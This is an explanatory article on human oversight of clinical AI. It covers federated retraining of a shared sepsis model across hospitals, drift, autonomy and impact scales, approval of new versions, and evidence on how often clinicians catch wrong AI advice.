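# Human oversight of clinical AI that is retrained across hospitals: autonomy levels, approval gates, escalation and decision records

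## How hospitals retrain a shared model, and where people can intervene

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians advice, alerts or predictions about a particular patient. Much of it now uses machine learning. Developers fit a statistical model to the records of past patients, and a hospital runs the model on its current patients. Some of these models are retrained on newer records after they enter use, and researchers have begun to test ways for several hospitals to retrain a model together without pooling those records. People who oversee such a system need to watch both the advice about each patient and the replacement of one version of the model by the next.

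This software often targets sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that can damage organs within hours, so early warning matters. In this example, which is invented along with its numbers, hospitals A, B and C share one sepsis warning model. The model uses each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100. When the score passes a threshold, an alert appears on the nurse's and doctor's screens. The software does not order tests or treatment itself, so the doctor examines the patient and then either orders cultures and antibiotics or dismisses the alert.

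The nearest real counterpart is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the US medical-records company Epic Systems. It recalculates a score for every patient every 15 minutes, and by Epic's count 731 hospitals were using its second version in August 2025. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated that version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The chance that the model scored a randomly chosen septic patient above a randomly chosen non-septic one ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Catching 60% of septic patients would have required a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. At such thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. Each health system had tuned the model on its own past patients, without any joint training, and a threshold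 that suits one system would not suit another.

### Locked models and adaptive models

Training adjusts a model's parameters, such as the weight it gives to blood lactate, a common sign of sepsis. A locked model's parameters stay fixed until someone releases a new version. A version is a fixed state of the model, with its own identifier, that people can test, release and withdraw. The first Epic model was locked. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a regression with static coefficients.

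An adaptive model is one that someone retrains on new data after it has entered clinical use. Usually this happens in batches. The three hospitals might collect a year of records, retrain, test the result and release it as version 2, and between releases the model behaves exactly like a locked one. A continuously learning model has no such pauses, because its parameters shift as each new patient's data arrive. The version behind Monday's alert may no longer exist on Tuesday, which leaves nobody a natural moment to test it. (Freezing a copy every month and releasing only the copy brings the moment back, and turns the continuous learner into a batch one.)

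Retraining in clinical use usually happens in batches, according to *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a review by an expert group that the UK medicines and devices regulator hosted. Few authorised devices report any retraining. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) describes a technical reason for caution. A model that keeps training only on new cases can fit them too closely and lose what it learned from old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Mixing a sample of old cases into each new batch reduces this effect, provided the hospital is still allowed to keep the old cases.

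### One round of federated learning

Many hospitals cannot retrain a model well on their own. *Improving Early Sepsis Onset Prediction Through Federated Learning* (Düsing and Cimiano, 2025) cites earlier findings that the average US hospital holds too few records to train a sepsis model reliably, while privacy law limits what hospitals may pool. Federated learning works around these limits by having each hospital train on its own records and send only model updates to a coordinator, the body that runs the training and combines the updates. *Federated Learning* (Jung, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for methods that train models where the data arise, including some that give each participant its own model. Healthcare projects mostly use an older and simpler method, federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues designed at Google for mobile phones (*Communication-Efficient Learning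 of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, 2016).

At the three hospitals one round goes like this:

1. The coordinator sends the current shared model to A, B and C, so that all three start from identical parameters.
2. Each hospital trains that model for a short while on its own patients, which produces three slightly different models.
3. Each hospital sends back its new parameters and the number of patients it trained on. The records stay where they are.
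4. The coordinator averages the parameters, weighting each hospital by its share of the patients.
5. The average becomes the new shared model, and the next round starts from it.

The formula for step 4 is

w = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + (n₃/n)·w₃

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the parameters from the three hospitals, n₁, n₂ and n₃ are their patient numbers, and n is the total. Suppose A has 6,000 patients, B has 3,000 and C has 1,000, and that after local training their values for one coefficient are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The shared value is then 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.43.

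The weights follow from training the model to minimize the average error over all patients. Each patient counts equally, so hospitals with more patients have more influence; weighting the hospitals equally would have given 0.33. The shared coefficient is much higher than C's own. If it belongs to blood lactate in a logistic regression, a value of b multiplies the odds of sepsis by e^b for each extra unit of lactate. That factor is about 1.11 in C's own records and 1.54 in the shared model. C's patients may really be different, or 1,000 patients may be too few for a stable estimate, and the average can't show which.

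The shared starting point in step 1 matters. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models, the result was far worse than either model if the two had started from different random parameters, but better than both if they had started from the same ones. The length of local training in step 2 is a compromise. If each hospital takes a single training step on all its data, averaging the results gives exactly the same update as one step on the pooled records. Longer local training only approximates training on pooled records, but in those experiments it reduced the number of rounds needed by a factor of 10 to 100.

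Updates can still reveal something about the records behind them. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol, secure aggregation, that lets the coordinator learn only the sum of the contributions. Each pair of participants agrees on random numbers that one adds to its contribution and the other subtracts, so the numbers cancel in the sum. In the example, the coordinator would get the total, 3,000 + 1,200 + 100 = 4,300, and divide it by 10,000 patients to get 0.43, without learning that C's coefficient was 0.10.

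Düsing and Cimiano tested this approach for sepsis by treating seven intensive care units, with 28,610 patients in total, as separate sites. They trained the shared model for 50 rounds, with three passes over the local data in each. It beat every unit's own model and came close to one trained on pooled records. But all seven units belonged to the same medical center, and separate hospitals probably differ more.

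Tian, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning for Multi-Center Sepsis Early Prediction with Privacy-Preserving*, used past records from three hospitals in China, with 371, 58 and 24 training patients. The largest hospital therefore had 82% of the weight and the smallest 5%. All 24 patients at the smallest hospital had sepsis, so local training there included no examples of patients without it. The test set included no patients from that hospital, so the published results don't show how well the shared model would work there. Among the other two hospitals' patients, the shared model detected 32 of 57 sepsis cases, compared with 36 for a model the team trained on pooled data. The team calls the loss slight, but with only 57 cases it is hard to tell.

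Both were experiments on stored data, and no doctor acted on the output. They also show the difference between a training round and a released version. Fifty rounds produce fifty averaged models, but doctors should use at most one of them, and only after someone has tested it and decided to release it.

### Drift, and why people retrain

Hospitals retrain mainly because of drift, a change in patients, equipment or practice that makes current data differ from the training data. Rotalinti and colleagues divide it by what changes:

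- Covariate drift is a change in the inputs. In one evaluation that they cite, a software update to mammography machines tripled the number of women whom an AI system would have recalled, although the AI model was the same as before.
- Target drift is a change in how often the outcome occurs or in how people label it. Hospitals define sepsis in different ways, and a model built on one definition does poorly under another.
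- Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome, for example when new clinical guidelines move the threshold for a diagnosis.

Falling accuracy alone does not show which of these has happened, and the remedy depends on the cause. After the mammography update, resetting the threshold was enough. A new definition of sepsis would probably mean relabelling old cases and retraining the model.

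Some drift is slow. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports how a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 performed on patients admitted in 2017–2019. Per 100 of the later patients, of whom about 11 would have sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from 2008–2010.

Other drift appears within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the first Epic model before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and total alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. The workload of the people who answer alerts can therefore change quickly. The increase does not prove that the model had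 become less accurate, because the team did not measure accuracy and the patients who remained were sicker.

In a federation, drift may also affect only one site. If C buys a new lactate analyser and its local coefficient moves from 0.10 to 0.30, the shared value moves from 0.43 to 0.45. Retraining barely adapts the model to the change at C, and it slightly alters the model for A and B, where nothing happened.

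Retraining can also make a model worse, because a model in use affects the records that people later train on. If an alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the record shows a high lactate without sepsis, and the next version will give lactate less weight. The opposite error is also possible. The definition that Wong, Currey and colleagues used counts a patient as septic only if someone has ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. They raise this as a possible bias in their study, though sepsis rates at the four health systems stayed close to their earlier levels. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation on intensive care data in which models in use could impair their own later performance and that of other models. This is a reason to test every retrained version,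 however well the last one did.

### Advice about one patient, release of one version

A doctor reviewing an alert and a committee reviewing version 2 of the model both provide human oversight, but they work with different evidence. The doctor has minutes to consider the chart and the patient. Unlike the committee, she may know that her patient takes a beta-blocker, which keeps his pulse slow and his score low. The committee has weeks to examine thousands of past cases, and its mistakes reach every patient at every hospital that installs the version.

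Neither can replace the other. Suppose version 2 lowers the share of true alerts from 25% to 20%. A doctor who answers 20 alerts a month would expect four true ones instead of five, a difference too small to notice, but over 3,000 alerts across the three hospitals, the number of true ones would fall from 750 to 600. Reviewing alerts also misses patients who never trigger one, who made up 40% of the sepsis cases at the thresholds in the Epic validation.

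In April 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many sepsis alerts. They could dismiss alerts one at a time, but more kept coming until the hospital's clinical AI committee switched the model off. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021), co-written by a chair of that committee, concludes that clinicians and the committee need a way to communicate. Clinicians should report when predictions stop matching their judgment or when practice on the ward changes. The committee should monitor accuracy and tell clinicians how it responded to the problems they reported.

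Five parties can act in the running example. The clinician, the hospital and the manufacturer have some part in both the advice and the release, while the coordinator and the regulator act only on the release.

| Who | Advice about one patient | Release of one version |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Follows or overrides the alert | Reports odd behaviour; sits on the hospital's committee in some cases |
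| Hospital | Sets the threshold, decides who receives alerts, can switch them off | Tests the version on its own patients and decides whether to install it |
| Coordinator | Has no part in it | Runs the rounds, pauses a site that sends abnormal updates, assembles the candidate version |
| Manufacturer | Writes the instructions for use | Tests and releases the version, and withdraws it if it fails |
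| Regulator | Has no part in it | Authorises the device and sets the terms on which it may change |

The manufacturer puts the model on the market and answers for it to the regulator. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the European Union, a notified body, an organisation that assesses devices before sale, approves the model. The coordinator is the newest of the five and may be a university, a consortium of hospitals or the manufacturer itself. *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (Gorkhali and Shrestha, 2026) proposes that the coordinator check which sites are fit to take part before each round, release each new version to a few pilot hospitals first, and return every site to the last approved version if performance drops. The design is based on the literature, and the paper leaves testing it in real hospitals to future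 work.

Even with a list of roles, it may be unclear when an update should start or who should notice that one is due. González and colleagues complain that the rules of recent years never specified either. A nurse at hospital C might see the false alarms first, but her hospital could only switch the alerts off, not retrain the shared model by itself. The coordinator might see nothing wrong in the average results, because 90% of the training patients are at A and B.

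## What an autonomy level says about a clinical AI system

A clinical AI system's autonomy level is what it may do without a person's approval, for a given task and setting. On adult wards at hospitals A, B and C, for example, the sepsis model may calculate scores and display alerts by itself, but a doctor must approve every test and drug. On the children's ward, the same model might not be allowed to do anything, because nobody has tested it on children.

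An autonomy level is a permission that people grant and can later widen or withdraw, whereas accuracy is something they measure. Suppose hospital A lets the software order blood cultures at every alert, while hospital B lets it only display the alert. Both run the same version, and it may be equally accurate at both, but its autonomy level is higher at A.

An autonomy level also doesn't measure clinical risk. If a quarter of sepsis alerts are true, 3,000 alerts include 2,250 for patients who don't have sepsis. Software that orders a lactate test at every alert without approval would cause 2,250 needless blood draws. Starting antibiotics without approval involves the same autonomy but could do far more harm, because it would expose those patients to side effects and allergic reactions.

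The level also does not indicate whether the model is adaptive. A hospital may let a locked model act alone and limit a model it retrains every month to giving advice.

### What the main scales grade

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out an influential engineering scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). It divides automation into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, so a system has a level for each function rather than one overall level.

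Parasuraman and colleagues list ten levels of automation for choosing and carrying out actions, from a human who does everything to a computer that acts and ignores the human. The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters a lot in a hospital. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. If busy staff ignore 30 of 100 sepsis alerts, those 30 patients get no order at level 5, but at level 6 they all get an order that nobody has checked.

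Several medical scales instead build on the levels used for self-driving cars. The Society of Automotive Engineers grades driving from level 0, no automation, to level 5, full automation, and *Levels of Autonomous Radiology* uses this as its model for reading scans. Bitterman and colleagues (2020) adapted the idea to medical AI in general. *When Doctors and AI Interact* lists their five levels as data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. The levels differ in who watches for a medical event and responds to it, who acts as backup, and how narrow the system's field is. At conditional automation, for example, the software responds and a clinician is the backup.

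A scale like this encourages people to shift responsibility from the doctor to the developer as the level rises. *When Doctors and AI Interact* objects that an algorithm's "autonomy" is hard to define, since it depends on the many people who shaped its instructions. This is a serious problem for assigning blame but matters less for setting permissions, because a hospital can decide what the software may do without determining how much of its behaviour is due to its programmers.

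The American Medical Association (AMA) had a different purpose. It maintains the codes that US insurers use to pay for medical services, and it needed words for the part of the work that a machine does. Frank, Jarrin and colleagues (2022), in *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines*, explain its three classes:

- Assistive software detects something relevant, such as a suspicious spot on an image, and leaves the analysis to the doctor.
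- Augmentative software also analyses or quantifies the data, and the doctor interprets the result.
- Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a clinical conclusion without a doctor's involvement.

The autonomous class has three levels. At level I, the software offers options, and nothing happens until a doctor acts on them. At level II, it starts the diagnosis or treatment but gives the doctor an opportunity to override it. At level III, it goes ahead unless the doctor takes the initiative to intervene. The AMA can therefore class a system as autonomous even if it isn't allowed to do anything to a patient. The classes mainly reflect who interprets the data, which makes sense for a payment system.

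The newest of the four scales, *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026), runs from L0, where the clinician does everything, through assistive (L1) and advisory (L2) systems to L5, where software works from diagnosis to treatment without real-time supervision. L3 is the important step because it is the first level at which the software acts rather than informs. Shujaat assigns levels to individual functions rather than whole products. In one implant system, the module that outlines the anatomy on a scan is at L2, because a clinician confirms the outline, and the module that guides the drill along an approved path is at L3. A level also applies only within a "clinical operating domain", which specifies the setting, patients, procedure, equipment and how reversible a step is. The framework is one author's proposal, and nobody has yet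 checked whether two people using it would assign the same levels.

| Scale | What it grades | Where the sepsis model falls | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Degree of automation in four functions | High for gathering and analysing data, low for choosing treatment, none for carrying it out | Gives no single level |
| Bitterman and colleagues | Who monitors, who responds, who is the backup | Clinical decision support, the second of five levels | The software monitors, but only the clinician responds |
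| AMA, as Frank and colleagues explain it | Who interprets the data | Probably augmentative | A likelihood of disease can also count as an autonomous conclusion |
| Shujaat | How much execution people delegate | L1 for the alert, L2 for the risk score | One product, two levels |

The AMA entry is the least certain. Frank and colleagues give "likelihood of pathophysiology" as an example of a conclusion that autonomous software might reach, and a sepsis score is close to that. But a doctor still has to interpret the score, which suggests the system is augmentative. The AMA has since revised the classes, effective 1 January 2027, and according to its article *How CPT® codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice*, the revision distinguishes more clearly between assistive and augmentative. A summary of the revised classes by the consultancy LW Consulting lists risk scores under augmentative,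 but it is a paraphrase, so a hospital with money at stake should check the official wording.

The scales differ more once the software is allowed to act. Suppose the hospitals let the sepsis software order a repeat lactate test by itself. On the scale of Parasuraman and colleagues, the main change is in the last function, doing. On the AMA's scale, the software would move to autonomous level II or III, depending on whether the doctor has a chance to override the order. It fits neither of the nearest levels on Shujaat's scale well, because the order is a single step that no clinician started. At L3 a clinician starts the task, and at L4 the software starts and completes a workflow of several steps.

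Autonomy labels don't carry over from one scale to another. Software that proposes a diagnosis and waits for a doctor to act is autonomous (level I) on the AMA's scale and advisory (L2) on Shujaat's, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as either. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots and AI in clinical care, recommends reporting four things separately: what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the workflow runs without human input, and who approves, overrides and is responsible for the result. A written list of the system's permissions is probably more useful to a hospital than any autonomy level.

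### Autonomy and impact as two axes

Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, propose basing oversight on both autonomy and impact. Autonomy runs from L1, administrative support, through decision support and semi-automated work to L4, autonomous action, while impact is rated from low to critical. They wrote the scheme for hospitals and clinics that run clinical trials, where an L1 tool may produce both an internal summary and a consent explanation for participants. An error in the explanation could lead someone to join a trial without understanding it, whereas one in the summary wastes some time.

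In their scheme, a tool can therefore need closer oversight than one with more autonomy. They rate consent material as high impact and ask for approved content, ethics and legal review, and a way to reach staff. A tool that helps choose trial sites is one level higher in autonomy but only moderate in impact, and needs transparent criteria and local validation. During a pilot, people would check every high-impact output. For moderate-impact outputs, checking a documented sample may be enough if people also review every flagged or disputed case.

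A rough formula shows why both axes matter:

expected harm = wrong outputs × share that reach patients × harm from each

Accuracy affects the first factor, autonomy the second and impact the third. The second factor is the share of wrong outputs that go uncorrected, which is 1 if nobody reviews the outputs. With a reviewer, it is 1 minus the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. Take the 2,250 false sepsis alerts, and suppose a needless blood test does 1 unit of harm and a needless course of antibiotics does 20. If the software orders the tests without review, the harm is 2,250 × 1 × 1 = 2,250 units. If it only recommends antibiotics, and doctors stop 60% of the wrong recommendations, the harm is 2,250 × 0.4 × 20 = 18,000 units, eight times as much. The harm values are invented, but the example shows how a system that only advises can need more oversight than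 one that acts without review.

Wójcik and colleagues give a requirement for each level on each axis but not for combinations of levels, such as low autonomy with critical impact. They probably intend the stricter requirement to apply, since they demand the most stringent controls both for high-impact uses and for anything close to autonomous action on eligibility or safety. They also say that the scheme is unvalidated and that they developed it without consulting site staff, sponsors or regulators.

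*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) similarly proposes that the intensity of oversight should depend on autonomy, clinical consequences and the setting, among other things, and Shujaat treats risk as partly independent of the autonomy level. None of these proposals shows that a hospital using two axes would prevent more harm than one using a single scale, though the arithmetic makes a single scale hard to defend.

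### Permission to act and permission to learn

These scales grade what software does for or to a patient. Shujaat adds that anyone assigning a level should also specify the system's update policy, but none of the six levels depends on that policy. An adaptive model also needs a separate permission covering what it may change about itself without approval.

*ReclAIm* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2025) presents a prototype for which this second permission can be very broad. The prototype monitors and retrains models that classify medical images. It consists of agents, programs in which a large language model (here OpenAI's GPT-4.1) plans the steps and runs software tools. A master agent directs three others. The first trains image models and runs them on new images, the second compares the new results with the original test results, and the third retrains the model if any measure has fallen by more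 than 5%. The user can have the system stop after the comparison and wait for instructions, or let it run to the end without stopping.

Tzanis and Klontzas tested it with 18 models on five public collections of brain MRI, chest CT and chest X-ray images, and it retrained eight of them. The largest change was in a model for recognising COVID-19 on CT images. Its accuracy fell from 91.5% on the original test images to 60.0% on new ones, then rose to 91.7% on the new images after retraining. Retraining took about five minutes per model on average.

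In these experiments, autonomy was high in learning but low in acting. ReclAIm could decide that a model needed retraining, choose the method, retrain it and run the new version, all without a human. The image models themselves could only label pictures.

The results also show why a person might want to step in before a model is retrained. Only one of the five collections was split by date. In the others, the "new" images were a random part of the same collection, so drift cannot explain the COVID-19 model's collapse. A human reviewer might have looked for a fault in the model or the data before retraining it. A brain tumour model's overall accuracy fell only from 96.5% to 96.1%, but its precision for one tumour type (the share of its calls for that type that were right) fell from 0.995 to 0.941, enough to trigger retraining. After retraining, its overall accuracy was 96.4%. With about a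 dozen measures per model, one can easily fall by chance.

ReclAIm also needs the correct diagnosis for each new image, which hospitals often get late or not at all. Tzanis and Klontzas think humans should still approve updates, and acknowledge that the prototype lacks version control linked to the models in use.

For the sepsis model, it helps to split permission to learn into permission to train and permission to install. The coordinator can run training rounds without approval because the averaged models don't affect patients until a hospital installs one. Permission to install is far more serious, even if the software still only gives advice. A model that could install its own updates might stop flagging some patients at all three hospitals overnight, and requiring a doctor to approve every order would not protect those patients.

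### Eye screening without a doctor

Software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease is the usual example of autonomous AI in medicine. In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, Abramoff, Tobey and Char describe autonomous systems as ones that make clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator assumes medical liability. Abramoff founded Digital Diagnostics, which sells such a system, and co-wrote the AMA workgroup's paper, which uses the retinal exam as its example of the autonomous class. In 2022 the AMA changed the description in its code for the exam from "automated" to "autonomous", because "automated" suggests a more efficient workflow rather than a clinical judgment.

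This case is hard to place on Shujaat's scale. No clinician approves the result in real time, which is a feature of L5, a level Shujaat calls largely conceptual in dentistry. But the software only issues a result and doesn't treat patients, so it arguably falls below L3, where systems begin to act. Its level depends on whether a diagnosis counts as an action, which it does for a patient who is told her eyes are fine and goes home.

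Suppose the software screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, and correctly classifies 90% of those with the disease and 90% of those without it. It refers 180 people, 90 with the disease and 90 without, and an eye specialist examines all of them. It sends the other 820 home, including 10 with the disease, and no specialist sees those 10 until at least the next screening. The software makes the final decision only when it finds no disease, so researchers studying its safety should look most closely at the people it sends home.

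The permission also covers only one disease, one kind of photograph and a defined group of patients. A clinic told only that the software is "autonomous" would know very little about what it may use the software for.

### A worklist that only changes the order

Some radiology software moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's queue. It makes no diagnosis and removes nothing from the queue, so it looks like a mild form of assistance. It seems to fit Shujaat's description of L1, which includes alerts and support for efficiency.

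But moving one scan up the list moves others down. Suppose 60 scans are waiting and the radiologist reads ten an hour. She would finish the fifth scan after half an hour. If the software misses the bleeding on that scan and ranks it fiftieth, she finishes it after five hours. She still reads every scan, and she may read this one correctly, but too late to help the patient.

The tool had already changed the reading order before the radiologist sat down, so nobody approved the delay. Under Shujaat's checklist, software at L1 or L2 always needs approval before it carries out a clinical action. If reordering counts as such an action, the tool belongs at L3 or above.

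Wójcik and colleagues describe a more extreme version in trial recruitment. If a model silently leaves out patients and no human then sees them, no human has made any decision about them, and the loss goes largely unnoticed. The parallel is incomplete because a radiologist eventually reaches every scan on the worklist, but in an emergency a late reading can be as harmful as none.

A sensible policy would let the software reorder scans without approval but limit how far any scan can drop. If the limit is ten places, the scan in fifth place falls to fifteenth at worst, and the radiologist finishes it within 90 minutes. The limit also makes the software less useful for moving urgent scans up, so a hospital would have to consider both the patients whose scans move up and those whose scans move down when choosing it.

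### Advice that doctors nearly always follow

The sepsis alert is advice because a doctor can refuse it. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a paper on European data protection law, also counts a system as assisting if the health professional can choose whether to adopt its suggestion. But suppose doctors order antibiotics after 98 of 100 alerts, and only 25 of the 100 patients have sepsis. The doctors dismiss only two alerts, so they catch at most two of the 75 false ones. Some of the orders for patients without sepsis may be sensible precautions, but the 100 patients receive almost the same treatment as if the software had placed the orders itself.

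Courts may disregard the autonomy label in such a case. Wójcik and colleagues cite a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union that an automated score can itself count as the decision if the person acting on it relies heavily on it. They caution that it is untested whether missing out on a clinical trial would be a serious enough effect for the rules on automated decisions to apply. It is also uncertain how the ruling would apply to an alert on a hospital ward.

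It seems better for the hospital to keep the alert at its current autonomy level than to raise it, because the level describes what the software may do, not what doctors happen to do. Doctors still have the right to refuse, and a new team might use it more often. The hospital should separately measure how often doctors refuse and whether they refuse the right alerts. The follow rate alone is weak evidence of good or bad practice. If 97 of the 100 alerts had been true, following 98 would have been good practice. With only 25 true alerts, the same rate may be a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or of doctors who have no time to check.

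## Whether a clinician's review catches wrong advice: definition and experiments

Doctors who order antibiotics after 98 of 100 sepsis alerts can refuse but rarely do. Oversight is meaningful only if the reviewer can notice a wrong output and stop it before it affects the patient. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, according to BMJ Future Health (2026), so it matters how often this review stops wrong outputs.

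### Four conditions, and what European law asks for

Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen (2026) argue in a commentary that a clinician's involvement is not enough by itself. They set four conditions, which Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises. For the sepsis alert, the conditions might look like this:

- Knowledge of the system: the doctor knows roughly how many alerts are false on her ward and which patients the model handles badly.
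- Time to assess its outputs: she can read the chart and see the patient before she orders anything.
- Authority to challenge its recommendations: she can dismiss an alert without asking a superior.
- Practical ability to intervene: she can cancel an order, and the cancellation reaches the nurse before the patient gets the drug.

A shortage of time, knowledge or authority can make the others ineffective. Suppose a doctor gets 24 alerts in a night shift, 18 of them false, and a proper check takes ten minutes. Checking them all would take four hours, but she has only one, so she checks six chosen at random and accepts the rest. Even if she judges those six perfectly, she will catch on average 4.5 of the 18 false alerts, or 25%. More authority would not raise that figure, and more knowledge would help only if it helped her choose which six to check.

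Doctors' knowledge of a model's errors also goes out of date when the model changes. If version 1 often raises false alarms for dialysis patients, doctors learn to dismiss those alerts. Version 2 may correct the fault, but doctors who haven't heard about the change will keep dismissing alerts that are now right. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, which defines meaningful oversight in similar terms, points out that a clinician can't inspect the training data, change an update or detect drift alone.

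The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between manufacturer and hospital. Article 14 requires the manufacturer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26(2) requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*).

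Three of the four conditions have a clear counterpart in these two articles. The fourth, time, has none unless "necessary support" includes it. A hospital could train and authorise a doctor who still has only 30 seconds per alert. Article 14 also names automation bias, which the four conditions cover only indirectly.

Dennstädt and colleagues expected the duties for high-risk systems to apply from August 2026. They cite a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready. An amendment has since postponed the duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

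Some critics doubt that better conditions for the reviewer would be enough. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, call this kind of oversight more a symbolic reassurance than a protection. Part of their argument is that clinicians work under constraints that keep them from seriously questioning AI outputs, a problem the four conditions address. But they also argue that a single reviewer may not detect harm to particular groups of patients, and the four conditions don't solve that. To find such harm, or to notice a small drop in the share of true alerts, someone has to count errors across many patients.

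### From conditions to a catch rate

The four conditions describe what a reviewer needs, while the catch rate measures what the review achieves. If every error counts equally, the formula for expected harm reduces to a count of errors:

errors reaching patients = wrong outputs × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a model gives advice in 10,000 cases and is wrong in 5% of them, or 500. If clinicians catch 40% of the wrong outputs, they correct 200, and 300 reach patients. The manufacturer then releases an update that is wrong in 4% of cases, or 400. At the same catch rate, 240 errors reach patients, 60 fewer than before. But if the catch rate falls to 25%, clinicians correct 100 and 300 reach patients, the same number as before the update. If it falls below 25%, more errors reach patients than before, even though the updated model is more accurate.

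The catch rate might fall because clinicians who rarely meet an error check less, but it can also fall when they are as careful as before. Suppose 250 of the original 500 errors are obvious and clinicians catch 70% of them, while the other 250 are subtle and they catch 10%. They catch 175 + 25 = 200 errors, the original 40%, and 300 reach patients. If retraining removes 100 of the obvious errors, clinicians catch 105 + 25 = 130 of the remaining 400, or 32.5%, and 270 reach patients. At a 40% catch rate, only 240 would have, so the update achieves half the expected improvement. An update that cut wrong outputs to 3% could not increase the number of errors reaching patients, even with no review, because only 300 errors would remain.

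Review can also add errors, because clinicians sometimes overrule correct advice:

wrong decisions = wrong outputs × (1 − catch rate) + right outputs × overrule rate

The overrule rate is the share of right outputs that clinicians replace with something wrong. The first version gives 9,500 right outputs. If clinicians overrule 2% of them, they add 190 errors to the 300 they failed to catch. The total is 490, only 10 fewer than without review. With a 40% catch rate, review reduces the total only if the overrule rate stays below 200/9,500, or 2.1%. This limit falls as the model improves, to 160/9,600, or 1.7%, for the updated version.

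A low catch rate doesn't prove automation bias, because clinicians who accept wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it. To measure the advice's influence, researchers need to compare clinicians who saw it with clinicians who didn't, and several well-known experiments lack that comparison.

### Doctors who receive a wrong diagnosis

Clinicians' reported trust in advice is a poor substitute for counting how often they accept it. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study mainly of nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

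Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, counted doctors' diagnoses instead. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 consultations they saw suggestions from an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and in the other 120 the assistant ran out of their sight. The team planted no errors because the cases were difficult enough for the assistant to make its own.

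When the assistant displayed a wrong diagnosis, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), so the catch rate was at most 43%. But doctors who could not see the wrong suggestion made the same mistake in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 37, so it may have been due to chance.

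A doctor can also reject a wrong diagnosis and submit a different wrong one. With the assistant, doctors put a correct diagnosis first in 79 consultations, and in 73 their first diagnosis matched a correct suggestion. If all 73 were right, doctors put a correct diagnosis first in at most six of the 51 consultations with a wrong suggestion (12%). The same subtraction for doctors without the assistant gives at most 14 of 47 (30%). This calculation depends on how the team classed matches, but it suggests 43% is generous.

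The assistant was still useful on balance. Doctors who used it had the right diagnosis among their first three in 75% of consultations, compared with 65% for doctors without it. Most of the improvement came in hard cases, and doctors did slightly better alone in the easiest quarter of cases, though that comparison was exploratory. The study can't show how often the assistant would mislead doctors in everyday practice, because the team chose hard cases and did not let the doctors look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

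People may not notice when AI has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 65 of 185 medical students became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than students with unchanged accuracy did. The students were early in their training, so the result may not apply to experienced doctors.

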